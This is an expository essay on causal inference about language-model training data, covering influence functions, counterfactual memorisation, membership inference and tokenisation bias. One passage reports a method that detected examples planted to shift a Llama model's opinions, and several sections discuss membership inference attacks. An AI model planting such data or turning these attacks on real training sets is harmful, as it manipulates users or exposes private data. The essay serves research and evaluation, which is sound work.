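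Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that the effect of obesity is well defined without any particular method of changing it. In a structural model, setting X to x means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. Y(x) is the resulting value of Y. If X already equals x, the replacement changes no values, so Y(x) = Y. Consistency is therefore a theorem. Pearl had argued earlier, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, that the model should include the side effects of an intervention as causal relationships.

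He compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. We can change the pressure only by changing the gas's volume, temperature or amount, but we still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. He also gives a practical reason for studying such effects. Researchers might learn about smoking from experiments that vary cigarette advertising, but the effect of smoking is more likely than the effect of advertising to carry over to a country where people respond differently to advertisements.

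Pearl accepts that someone may want to know the effect of a particular method, and he would give it a separate symbol. He also agrees that some instructions are incomplete. For example, "Paint the wall red or blue" generally gives a range of outcomes unless we add assumptions.

### An exact change to a file

Interventions on training data are unusually easy to define well. A researcher can publish the exact change to the data file (delete these lines, or replace this document with that one) and the program that trains on the result, which is a more complete description than anyone can give of a change in a person's weight.

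Pearl's approach also works well, because the training program is a structural equation, θ = g(A, R, S). Setting A to 0 while keeping the rest of the corpus, R, and the seed, S, unchanged describes deletion or masking, depending on how we write g. Replacing the page or deleting its paraphrases also changes R, so on a SWIG we split both A and R, and the weights become θ(a, r). Saying only "without the page" leaves all these possibilities open, as "red or blue" does. If we ignore the case where the page only moves, the word-count model gives a probability from 0.429 to 0.556, and the top answer could be either date.

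Both sides would therefore ask for similar information about a missing document. They would still disagree about a question such as "What would the model have answered if it hadn't known when the bridge opened?" A developer could bring this about by deleting every page with the date, by adding pages with other dates, or by training the finished model to avoid the question. Each method could affect what the model knows about the rest of the town. On Hernán and Taubman's view, this question has the same defect as the one about obesity. Pearl would allow it if the causal model of training included a variable for knowing the date, but it isn't obvious how to define that variable in terms of the weights.

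If the treatment is defined as the exact training file, consistency holds easily, but overlap fails in comparisons of existing models because practically no two labs train on the same file. VanderWeele and Hernán similarly warn that treating each version as a separate treatment may leave too few patients for each one. A researcher who can retrain a model avoids this problem because they can create both files and train on each.

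Replacing the bridge page with one unrelated page rather than another of the same length probably doesn't change the average answer over many runs. In a single run, though, the choice of page changes the weights slightly, and later updates can magnify the difference. Treatment-variation irrelevance can therefore be a good approximation for averages and still fail for one model.

### The seed and the hardware

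Even specifying the exact training file doesn't determine the model, because randomness in training acts like a hidden version of the treatment. The same lab could train twice on that file, without the page, and get "1931" with one seed and "1934" with another, so Y(0) would still have two values.

We can solve this by putting the seed on the graph, as the SWIG of the training run does, so that each run has a single θ(0). We also need to account for hardware, either by adding a variable for it with an arrow into θ or by forcing every machine to do its arithmetic in the same order, as Donaghy and colleagues did. If Y is a single answer, the prompt and the random draw used in sampling must also stay the same.

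Keeping the seed fixed doesn't necessarily keep the data order fixed. Suppose a program shuffles 1,000 documents. If the developer deletes one before the shuffle, the same random numbers can put the other 999 in a very different order. The two runs then start from the same weights but see most documents at different steps. To preserve the order, the developer can remove the document after the shuffle, or mask it, which also keeps every other document in its original batch. Anyone making a claim about "the same run without the document" should specify which of these changes they mean.

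Another solution is to make the outcome a distribution. The unit is then a training recipe, meaning a corpus and a program without a fixed seed, and Y(a) is the distribution of answers the recipe would produce under treatment a. Consistency means that the answers of models actually trained under treatment a are draws from Y(a). Seeds no longer need to match, but the result describes the recipe rather than one finished model.

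Nguyen and colleagues show that randomness in training can hide the effect of a single example. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training example, using ten different initial weights or ten different data orders and several late checkpoints from each run. They tested whether each example's effect on a test image's loss stood out from the noise. With 150 training images from three classes of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when the data order varied and 0.331 when the initial weights varied. A large p-value means that noise alone could easily produce a difference of that size. With 500 small colour photographs, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. A few pairs of training and test images still showed stable effects. The effect of one page among millions of documents would probably be even harder to detect, unless the question concerns something that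 hardly any other page mentions.

### Comparing distributions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues build the distribution into their definition of influence. Let μ_D be the distribution of trained models for dataset D, and let m be a measurement of a model, such as the probability it gives to "1931". The distributional influence of example z is

DistInf(z) = Δ(distribution of m under μ_D, distribution of m under μ_D∖z)

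where D∖z is the dataset without z, and Δ is a chosen measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of Δ can change which example appears most important. In one regression task, removing the point ranked first by Wasserstein distance made predictions much more variable, but removing a different point changed the mean most. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers predicted which images they could remove to reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

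An invented example shows how this could matter for the bridge. Suppose every model trained with the page gives "1931" a probability of 0.55 and "1934" a probability of 0.45. Without the page, half the models give "1931" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.15. The page then has no effect on the mean probability of "1931", which is 0.55 in both cases. But "1931" is the top answer for every model trained with the page and for only half of those trained without it.

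If Y is whether the answer is "1931", its mean determines its whole distribution. Looking beyond the mean helps only when the outcome can take more than two values, as a probability can.

Earlier studies found that attribution methods often fail to predict how a retrained model will change when one example is removed from its training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise may explain much of this. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models only slightly, and it takes many runs to measure the shift. A method might predict the shift correctly even if it can't predict the result of a single retraining run.

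Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. They imagine someone who sees a measurement from a trained model, such as its loss on a test question, and has to guess whether the training data included a group of documents. The guesser can wrongly decide that the group was absent (a false alarm) or wrongly decide that it was present (a miss). The *f-influence* of the group is the curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

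A single average isn't enough to measure a training example's influence, because which example matters more can depend on the purpose. Suppose two examples are harmful. Removing the first always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, because its effect is reliable, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

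A curve for every document would be hard to use, so they reduce it to one number. When the two distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart, μ determines the whole f-influence curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, β is the lowest possible miss rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a group with μ = 1 goes undetected 74% of the time, and one with μ = 3 only 9%. The sign of μ shows the direction of the effect.

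Panda and colleagues justify using bell curves with an argument that resembles the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar steps, and they prove that the combined curve approaches a bell curve as the number of steps grows. If a group has influence μ at each of k steps, its total influence is at most μ√k, so an influence of 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps adds up to at most 1. The limit excludes cases like their second example, where nine runs in ten stay the same and one changes a lot, so a single number could be misleading for a document that occasionally has a large effect. They also applied their method to the data used to train the language model Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, and report that it reliably found examples planted to change the model's opinions.

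### What influence functions estimate

Few people can afford to retrain a large model for every document they want to study, so many use influence functions. These start from the finished model and estimate how it would respond to a tiny change in the weight of one example. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the method assumes that the weights θ̂ minimise the average loss over n examples. Adding a small extra weight ε to example z moves the minimum at the rate

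dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the method multiplies this rate by −1/n to estimate the effect of deletion.

The word-count model shows what can go wrong even when all the assumptions hold. Its probability for "1931" is exactly the one that minimises the total log loss over all mentions of either date. Give the page weight w, where 1 means full inclusion and 0 means removal. With the guide present,

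Y(w) = (5 + 2w) / (9 + 2w)

The slope at w = 1 is 8/121 = 0.066, so the influence function predicts that removing the page will lower the probability by 0.066. The true drop is 0.081. This error is small, but it grows if we also remove the guide, which has the same slope. The predicted drop for both is 0.132, which leaves a probability of 0.504 and "1931" as the top answer. In fact the probability falls to 0.429 and the top answer becomes "1934". The slope is correct at w = 1, but each document's effect increases as the other loses weight, and a linear prediction doesn't account for this.

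For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions often disagreed with retraining but agreed better with the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes what happens if the model stops fitting one example while its weights and its predictions on other data stay close to what they were. Zhu and Cangelosi give several reasons for the disagreement with retraining, including random initial weights and loss surfaces with many minima. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that influence estimates capture a local change to the model, while retraining can change it more globally.

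More recent work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives a better reason for using influence functions with neural networks. They compare influence functions with unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every update of a training run. The batches stay the same and only that example's weight changes, which corresponds to partly masking a document. They prove that if training settles into a local minimum and several technical conditions hold, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The loss can have more than one minimum. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training.

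On this account, shifting each of many trained models by its influence estimate gives approximately the distribution that retraining without the example would produce. The approximation holds for small changes in weight, and the theorem about unrolled differentiation requires training to converge. Zhu and Cangelosi note that developers often stop before reaching a minimum. H may then have no usable inverse, so software replaces it with an approximation and adds a "damping" term, which also changes what the method computes.

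Better approximations wouldn't remove the difference between reweighting and deletion, which Li and colleagues found even when they computed both effects exactly.

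## Estimating the effect from many models or from one

Training a model many times, with and without a document, gives the most direct estimate of the document's effect. Other designs need only one new training run or none, but they depend on stronger assumptions and estimate different effects.

| What the researcher has | New training runs | Effect estimated | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
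| Many models, each trained on a random subset | Hundreds | One document's effect, averaged over runs | Random inclusion |
| One model trained with random inclusion | One | Average over many documents | Random inclusion, stability |
| A finished model, with lists of documents inside and outside its training set | None | Average over the included documents | No unmeasured differences between the lists, overlap, stability |
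| A finished model, with its checkpoints and data order | None | Average over one batch of documents | Parallel trends, no anticipation |
| A finished model, with the ranking that decided what went in | None | Average over items near the cutoff | Continuity at the cutoff |

### Hundreds of models

Counterfactual memorisation is the effect of training on a document on a model's ability to predict that same document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it for language models as

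mem(x) = E[M(θ, x) | x in the training set] − E[M(θ, x) | x left out]

where M(θ, x) is the share of tokens in document x that a model with weights θ predicts correctly. The averages run over random training sets and seeds.

They took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document is therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models provide an estimate for every document in that collection.

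Unusual texts, including tables, multilingual pages and passages in capital letters, had the highest scores. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models not trained on it. A stock-market notice built from a common template scored only 0.036, because a model could learn the template from other notices. The hardest texts also had low scores, since even models trained on them couldn't predict them well. The models were small, with about 112 million weights, and went through their data 60 times, so we can't infer much from these scores about how much a model memorises in a single pass.

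This design estimates an average for a training recipe. Lesci and colleagues call the result "architectural" memorisation, because it averages over initial weights and data orders and so doesn't describe any specific model. The design also averages over corpora that are missing three quarters of the other documents, where one document may matter more than it does in the full corpus.

The estimate for one document can be noisy even with 400 models. Suppose the bridge page is in the training data of 100 of them, and 70% of those answer "1931", against 30% of the rest. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 40-point effect is obvious, but a 3-point effect would be indistinguishable from noise.

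Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used the same method to measure interference between documents. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, and estimated the effect of every record on every other. Most records were unique, but 500 came in groups of five near-copies, which differed from one another by only a token or two in the answer.

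Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-copies, the reduction was only 0.50, and the most influential record had only about 1.3 times the effect of the next. We should expect this from the design, because a training set that leaves out one version has a 94% chance of including at least one of the other four, so the model has usually seen nearly the same text.

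When given the question, the model reproduced the answers in these records much more closely than those in unique records, with average similarity scores of 0.36 and 0.07 respectively. Leaving out one version has little effect because the others remain, as with the bridge page and the tourist guide, so a small effect does not show that the model had barely memorised the record.

Another common test counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this test implicitly assumes that the model couldn't have completed the text without training on it. The assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage, but not for a record with near-copies elsewhere in the training data or for a short answer such as "1931".

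Researchers have used the many-model design on models with up to a billion weights. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens for a strong membership attack. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a random document from the training set scores higher than a random document from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In practical settings the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, so even a researcher with many models often cannot reliably identify training documents.

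### One run with random inclusion

Even and colleagues describe the usual ways of evaluating a membership attack as causal studies. Evaluation with many runs is a randomised trial, in which the evaluator tosses a coin for each test document, trains a separate model with or without it, and records the attack's score. Evaluation with one run is a randomised trial with interference. The evaluator tosses a coin for each of n documents and trains a single model on those that come up heads, so inclusion is still random but the documents share one set of weights. Evaluation of a finished model is an observational study with interference, in which the evaluator does not control inclusion and can only compare documents known to be in the training set with others known to be outside it.

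Randomisation identifies the average effect even in the one-run design:

E[Yᵢ | Aᵢ = 1] = E[Yᵢ(1) | Aᵢ = 1] = E[Yᵢ(1)]

Yᵢ(1) is the marginal potential outcome, in which document i is included and the other inclusions are left as their coins determined. The first step uses consistency. The second holds because the coin for document i is independent of all the other coins and of the potential outcomes, so training sets with and without document i have, on average, the same mix of other documents. The same steps for Aᵢ = 0 give E[Yᵢ(0)].

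So identification survives interference. But computing the effect would require the distribution of the data over many runs, and the evaluator has just one.

Suppose one document makes the model memorise all the others more strongly. Including any other document in the training set raises that document's score by 0.3 when the first document is present, but by only 0.1 when it is absent. A coin toss decides whether the first document is included, so the average effect is 0.2. An evaluator who tests a million documents in one training run will get almost exactly 0.3 or almost exactly 0.1, and testing more documents won't bring the estimate closer to 0.2.

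Even and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that training is stable. They use two bounds on what happens when someone swaps one training document for another:

- α bounds the change in the model's average loss on new documents.
- β bounds the change in its loss on any other document in the training set.

If the attack score is the negative of the loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − Ce⁻ᵗ,

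|estimated effect − true average effect| = O(√(t/n) + √(ntα²) + √(ntβ²))

where C is a constant, a larger t gives a more certain but looser bound, and O means "up to a constant factor".

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of documents grows. The other terms come from interference. Each of the n coin tosses can shift the average loss on new documents by up to α. The shifts partly cancel, so their total is about α√n rather than αn. For the estimate to converge, α√n has to approach zero, so α must shrink faster than 1/√n, written α = o(1/√n). With 10,000 documents, an α of 0.0001 adds an error of about 0.01, while an α of 0.01 adds an error of about 1, which makes the bound useless.

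This condition on α is often plausible. In regularised convex problems, which include simple regressions but not neural networks, α is of order 1/N, where N is the size of the whole training set. Neural networks have no general guarantee, but Even and colleagues cite a result that gives almost the same rate for networks trained by gradient descent, if the loss is smooth, no single example can change it too sharply, and training stops early.

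The bound doesn't account for differences between seeds, because α is defined as an average over seeds and β compares runs with the same seed. If a program ignores its data with half of all seeds, and with the other half stores every training document perfectly while leaving its other predictions unchanged, then α and β are both zero. Yet a single run shows either no memorisation or complete memorisation, not the average. It is therefore safest to apply the guarantee only to the average effect for the seed that the evaluator used. For language models the difference may be small, since changing the seed barely affects the average loss.

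In a simulated regression task where the stability conditions hold, Even and colleagues found that evaluating with a single training run worked as well as evaluating with 400 separate runs. Both gave an average AUC of 0.561.

### Stability in a single pass

It is harder to judge whether β is small. If a model fits every training document perfectly, its loss on each one is zero whichever other document we swap, so β = 0. Even and colleagues therefore expect β to be small for large networks that nearly fit their training data.

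Language models trained in a single pass don't fit their data nearly that well. Even after 60 passes, Zhang and colleagues' small models predicted only 44% to 66% of the tokens in their training text. For a model trained in one pass, β would have to be small because one document among millions hardly affects the loss on any other.

This is plausible for documents on unrelated subjects, but β is the worst case over every possible swap and every other document. In Meeus and colleagues' experiment, near-copies affected one another almost as much as they affected themselves. Their models trained on only about 750 records, so the effects would be smaller in a large corpus. Still, β is unlikely to be negligible if the corpus contains rare facts that appear on only two or three pages.

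The proof doesn't need such a strict condition, because it uses β only to limit how much the *average* loss over the included documents changes when one document is swapped. If a page strongly affects four near-copies among 10,000 included documents, those four can move the average by at most 4/10,000. A greater risk to the estimate is a document that slightly shifts the loss on thousands of others in the same direction, as one page of a common template might.

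Single-pass training may also make the condition easier to meet. If a model has largely forgotten a document, its loss on that document behaves much like its loss on a new one, so a small α should be nearly enough. Even and colleagues didn't measure α or β in a language model, so the case for stability in a single pass rests on these arguments rather than an experiment.

The effect may also be tiny. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's single run, the model overfitted by about 1 percentage point on benchmark questions it had seen four times and by 19 points on questions it had seen 144 times. A standard loss-based attack detected no signal for ordinary text that appeared only once. An error of 0.01 would be harmless when estimating the effect of 144 repetitions but could be larger than the entire effect of a single page.

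### A finished model

Most evaluators have to work with a single finished model. Directly comparing documents included in its training data with documents excluded from it does not separate memorisation from differences between the texts.

Even and colleagues correct for this with the propensity score, π(x), which is the probability that a document with features x was in the training set. Their estimate is

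(1/n₁) Σ Yᵢ over included documents − (1/n₁) Σ [π(Xᵢ)/(1 − π(Xᵢ))] · Yᵢ over excluded documents

where n₁ is the number of included documents. An excluded document that looks typical of the training set counts several times, and one that looks out of place counts for little. The excluded group then resembles the included group, so the result is an effect on the treated.

Here is an invented example with 100 documents in each group:

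| Kind of document | Included | Excluded | Score if included | Score if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 80 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| News report | 20 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Training on a document raises its score by 0.1, whichever kind it is. But the average score is 0.64 for included documents and 0.36 for excluded ones, a difference of 0.28, because the model finds encyclopedia articles easier to predict. For encyclopedia articles π = 0.8, so each excluded article counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. Each excluded news report counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The corrected average for the excluded group is

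(20 × 4 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.25 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.54

and 0.64 − 0.54 gives the true effect of 0.10.

In practice evaluators don't know π, so they train a classifier to distinguish included from excluded documents and use its probabilities. This leads to the same conflict as with curation policies. If the classifier uses an article's date, it can separate the groups perfectly, and then no excluded document resembles an included one. If it uses too little information, it will miss real differences between the groups. Even and colleagues assume overlap for a summary of the text, such as its word counts, rather than for the text itself. The correction then works only if included and excluded documents with the same summary would have the same average score when left out.

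Their error bound for this design has the same stability terms as before, plus a term for mistakes in the estimated propensities. The sampling error also grows by a factor of 1/η, where η is the smallest probability that any document in the target population had of being left out. If η is 0.01, a few excluded documents may each count 99 times and dominate the result.

An alternative is to fit a regression to the excluded documents and use it to predict the score that each included document would have had without training. Combining this regression with the propensity correction gives a "doubly robust" estimate, which converges to the right answer if either the regression or the propensity model is correct. The combined estimate still requires overlap and stability.

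Even and colleagues tested the propensity correction in cases where they had a reference, meaning an evaluation in which the excluded documents came from the same distribution as the included ones:

| Experiment | Uncorrected AUC | Corrected AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression, true propensities | 0.669 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| Simulated regression, estimated propensities | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.561 |
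| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

In the simulation, the correction removed nearly all the bias when it used the true propensities, but left about a third of it when it used estimated ones.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they created the difference between the groups themselves by making the training images 90% clean and 10% noisy, and the excluded images 10% clean and 90% noisy. The classifier did worse on noisy images, which made the attack look stronger than it was. The appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.75 before correction and 0.66 after, but the pattern is the same.

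For the language model, they fine-tuned Pythia-70m on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used the other half as the reference. They used titles from the second Trump administration as the excluded group. The two administrations write so differently that the uncorrected attack looked nearly perfect, although it was only a little better than guessing.

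They also applied the method to Pythia-12b, a pretrained model with 12 billion weights, using six collections of text. The included and excluded documents differed greatly for scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub and medical papers from PubMed Central. The uncorrected attack seemed to work well on these three collections, but the correction removed most of this apparent success. Both the differences and the corrections were smaller for Hacker News, Wikipedia and general web pages. The researchers conclude that the model had memorised little of this text, which they note agrees with *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024).

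This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the other experiments because Pythia-12b has no reference for comparison. Some groups were also small. The GitHub collection had only 268 excluded documents, and the researchers kept about a fifth of the data for the evaluation. With so few documents and such large differences between the groups, a handful of excluded files could determine the corrected result.

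An outsider could instead look for another released model that did not train on the document and treat its output as Y(0). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* explains that this is difficult because the second model should have trained on similar but largely separate data. Developers tend to collect everything they can from the web, so their corpora overlap. Publication can add another bias. König and colleagues point out that the decision to publish a model is a collider if it depends on both the training recipe and the results, so the two can be associated among published models even if neither affected the other.

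### Following one run through its checkpoints

Some developers save copies of a model throughout training and publish them with the order of the training data. Researchers can use these checkpoints to measure how well the model predicted a text before and after training on it. Lesci and colleagues used them to estimate memorisation without training any new models.

Their method is difference-in-differences, which economists use to study policies that affect some places and not others:

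effect = (batch after − batch before) − (held-out text after − held-out text before)

Each term is an average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text better. The held-out text never appears in training, so the model's improvement on that text shows how much it would have improved on the batch without training on the batch.

Suppose that, just before training on a batch, the model's average log-likelihood is −2,100 on the batch and −2,000 on the held-out text. At a later checkpoint the figures are −1,900 and −1,850. The log-likelihood has risen by 200 on the batch and by 150 on the held-out text, so the estimated effect is 50. Because the held-out text was easier to predict from the start, comparing only the later figures would give −50, as if training on the batch had made the model worse at predicting it.

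The method depends on two assumptions. Parallel trends means that, without training on the batch, the model's predictions would have improved by the same amount on average for the batch as for the held-out text. The two kinds of text can still differ in difficulty, as in the example. No anticipation means that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. This holds if the counterfactual run keeps the same seed and data order, since the earlier weights can't depend on later text. If leaving out a document reshuffled the data, the earlier weights would be different too.

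Lesci and colleagues studied eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and measured each model's predictions every 1,000 steps through the first pass over the data. They treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group.

Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer. The smallest model had no detectable memorisation beyond the checkpoint right after it trained on the text. In the others, memorisation faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Text from early in training had a stronger immediate effect than later text, but the last groups of text were the most strongly memorised at the end of the pass. The researchers suggest that the learning rate, which falls during most of training, explains both findings, because large early updates store new text strongly but overwrite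 older text, while the smaller updates near the end overwrite less.

The pattern of memorisation in a model with 410 million weights also predicted the pattern in the largest model fairly well. This matters for anyone who can afford to study only small models, but all eight models belonged to the same family and were trained on the same English data.

The estimates describe one training run of each model, whereas Zhang and colleagues average over runs. They are still averages over groups of text, so we can't use them to determine whether a model memorised a particular page.

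Lesci and colleagues write Y_c(x; g) for the model's performance on text x at checkpoint c if it trains on x at step g. This notation seems to assume no interference, because it includes only the treatment of x, although the weights at checkpoint c depend on every batch up to that point. One way to fix the notation is to hold the treatment of all other text at its actual value. Then Y_c(x; ∞), the outcome if the model never trains on x, refers to a run that leaves out x and keeps everything else.

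Under this reading, the method allows some spillover. Other documents improve the model's predictions on both the batch and the held-out text, and subtracting one change from the other removes what they share. Parallel trends therefore includes the assumption that texts in the batch benefit from other documents as much as the held-out texts do.

This could fail if the developer removes duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out text. A held-out text might then have a near-copy in the training data, while a training text would not. The model would improve more on the held-out text, so the method would underestimate memorisation.

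A developer also couldn't use the estimate to predict what would happen if they left out the whole batch. Suppose that, in the earlier example, training on the batch improved the log-likelihood of the held-out text by 10 and of the batch's own text by 60. Difference-in-differences gives 50, because it subtracts the 10 as part of the common trend. That is the average effect of including a text when the rest of the batch stays in, provided that the rest of the batch also improves that text's log-likelihood by 10. Leaving out the whole batch would lower the log-likelihood of its own text by 60.

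### A cutoff in the vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar question about a model's vocabulary. A model reads "hello" as one unit if its vocabulary contains that token, and otherwise may have to read it as "he" and "llo". The treatment is whether a character string has its own token, and the outcome is the average log-probability the trained model gives those characters.

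Directly comparing strings that have their own tokens with strings that don't would be misleading, because those with their own tokens tend to be more common. But many tokenisers build their vocabulary one token at a time, in ranked order, and stop when it reaches a fixed size. With a limit of 32,000, the candidate ranked 32,000th gets in and the next one doesn't, though the two are probably almost equally common. This allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares items just above and just below a cutoff.

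The key assumption is continuity. Without the change in treatment, the average outcome would vary smoothly with rank, so any sudden jump at the cutoff is the effect of having a token. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes in a window of 5,000 candidates around the cutoff and allowed it to jump there:

outcome = intercept + slope × rank + ψ × (1 if the string has its own token, otherwise 0) + error

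The estimate of ψ is the size of the jump.

In a model with 57 million weights, strings with their own tokens had an average log-probability of −7.72 at the cutoff, compared with −10.60 for strings without. The difference of 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that a token made the characters about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the effect was around 1 nat, or a factor of about 2.7. A perfect model would show no effect, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser divided it. But the effect grew during most of training in the small model and didn't shrink during training even in the largest.

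These estimates apply to strings near the cutoff, in models trained with one seed. The results were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 candidates and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

This time the no-interference assumption is explicit. Lesci and colleagues state in a footnote that giving one string a token must not affect the others, and that overlapping tokens violate this. For example, if "hello" loses its token, the model trains more on "he" and "llo". Lesci and colleagues therefore excluded tokens that are part of longer tokens in the vocabulary.

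These tokens are excluded from the analysis but remain in the model, where they affect the predictions for every string that contains them. All the strings also share the same weights, and raising the probability of one lowers the probability of others. But the design can still work despite much of this spillover, for the same reason as difference-in-differences. If spillover from the rest of the vocabulary varies smoothly with rank, it can't produce a jump at the cutoff. The jump then measures the effect of giving one string a token while the rest of the vocabulary stays the same.

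The effect of adding one token doesn't determine the effect of enlarging the whole vocabulary. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gives tokens to 24,000 strings at once and changes how often the model sees all the fragments that those strings used to share. A developer who wants to enlarge the vocabulary therefore needs a different quantity from ψ, although Lesci and colleagues suggest that a positive ψ could be a sign that a larger vocabulary would help.

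The same design could work for documents. Suppose a developer scores every web page for quality and keeps those above a threshold. The score alone determines whether a page is included, so overlap fails and the adjustment formula can't be used. A researcher with the finished model and the scores, including those of rejected pages, could still compare the model's predictions on pages just above and just below the threshold. That would estimate the average effect of inclusion for borderline pages, and it would apply to the bridge page only if that page's score was close to the threshold.

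## Claims about one model or one output

The designs in the previous section all estimate averages. But the person who asked about the bridge has one model, which trained on the page and answered "1931". Their question is about what *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) calls "causes of effects", meaning whether a particular cause produced an outcome that has already happened.

### Why the claim needs two worlds

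Suppose someone says, "This answer would not have appeared without the page." The page was in the data and the model answered "1931", so by consistency Y(1) = 1. The claim is that Y(0) = 0. Among all the models that had the page and answered "1931", the claim is true for the share

P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y(1) = 1)

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity. It is a probability about Y(0), which appears only on the graph for a = 0, conditional on Y(1), which appears only on the graph for a = 1.

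The earlier figure of 34% needed only one graph, because it conditioned on A alone.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats cross-world claims as claims about a joint distribution, in this case that of Y(0) and Y(1). A larger experiment wouldn't reveal that distribution, just as in the drug trial described earlier.

### Three links with the same averages

In the labs example, 54% of the models that had the page answered "1931", and 34% would have done so without it. At least 20% of these models must answer "1931" only because the page is there, since removing it lowers the rate by that much. At most 54% can, because only 54% give that answer when they have the page. Dividing both limits by 0.54 gives a probability of necessity between 0.37 and 1.

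More generally, if p₁ is the rate with the page and p₀ the rate without it for the same group of models, the limits are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions.

To see why the range is so wide, imagine that a single random number U between 0 and 1 settles each model's answer, and that the curation policy accounts for everything else. A model from a loose lab answers "1931" if U is below 0.6 with the page, or below 0.4 without it. For a strict lab the cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.1. We still have to say how the number in one world relates to the number in the other:

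- With a shared draw, both worlds use the same U. A model from a loose lab loses "1931" only if U lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
- With independent draws, each world gets its own number. A model from a loose lab that answered "1931" has a 60% chance of answering something else without the page, and one from a strict lab has a 90% chance.
- With opposite draws, one world uses U and the other uses 1 − U. A model that answered "1931" had a low U, so it gets a high number without the page and never gives the same answer.

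Here are the shares of all the models that had the page:

| When the model answers "1931" | Shared draw | Independent draws | Opposite draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the page | 0.340 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Only with the page | 0.200 | 0.342 | 0.540 |
| Only without the page | 0 | 0.142 | 0.340 |
| Never | 0.460 | 0.318 | 0.120 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 0.54 and the first and third add up to 0.34, so those two averages don't determine which column is correct.

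### Assumptions that narrow the range

The opposite draws seem implausible, because a third of the models would answer "1931" only if the page were left out of their training data. Tian and Pearl's monotonicity assumption rules out such models by requiring that including the page never turns a "1931" into another answer. Under this assumption, the probability of necessity is exactly 0.37.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for training runs. Removing any page slightly changes all the later updates, so a few models could switch to "1931" by accident. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proposes a weaker condition that allows such accidents and requires only that the page never lowers the *probability* of "1931" in any underlying circumstances. Its formula gives a range of 0.37 to 0.73 when applied to the rates pooled over all labs, and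 an upper limit of 0.70 when applied to loose and strict labs separately.

Watson and Beckers work with models in which some randomness remains even with every cause fixed, and they treat the draws in the two worlds as independent given all the causes. Suppose the page had no effect, so that every model answered "1931" with probability 0.54 with or without it. With independent draws, 46% of the models that answered "1931" would still have answered something else without the page, only because they would have drawn again, whereas with a shared draw none would. Watson and Beckers recognise the same problem in medicine, where an ineffective drug would still "harm" some patients by this measure, and suggest using that level of harm as a baseline.

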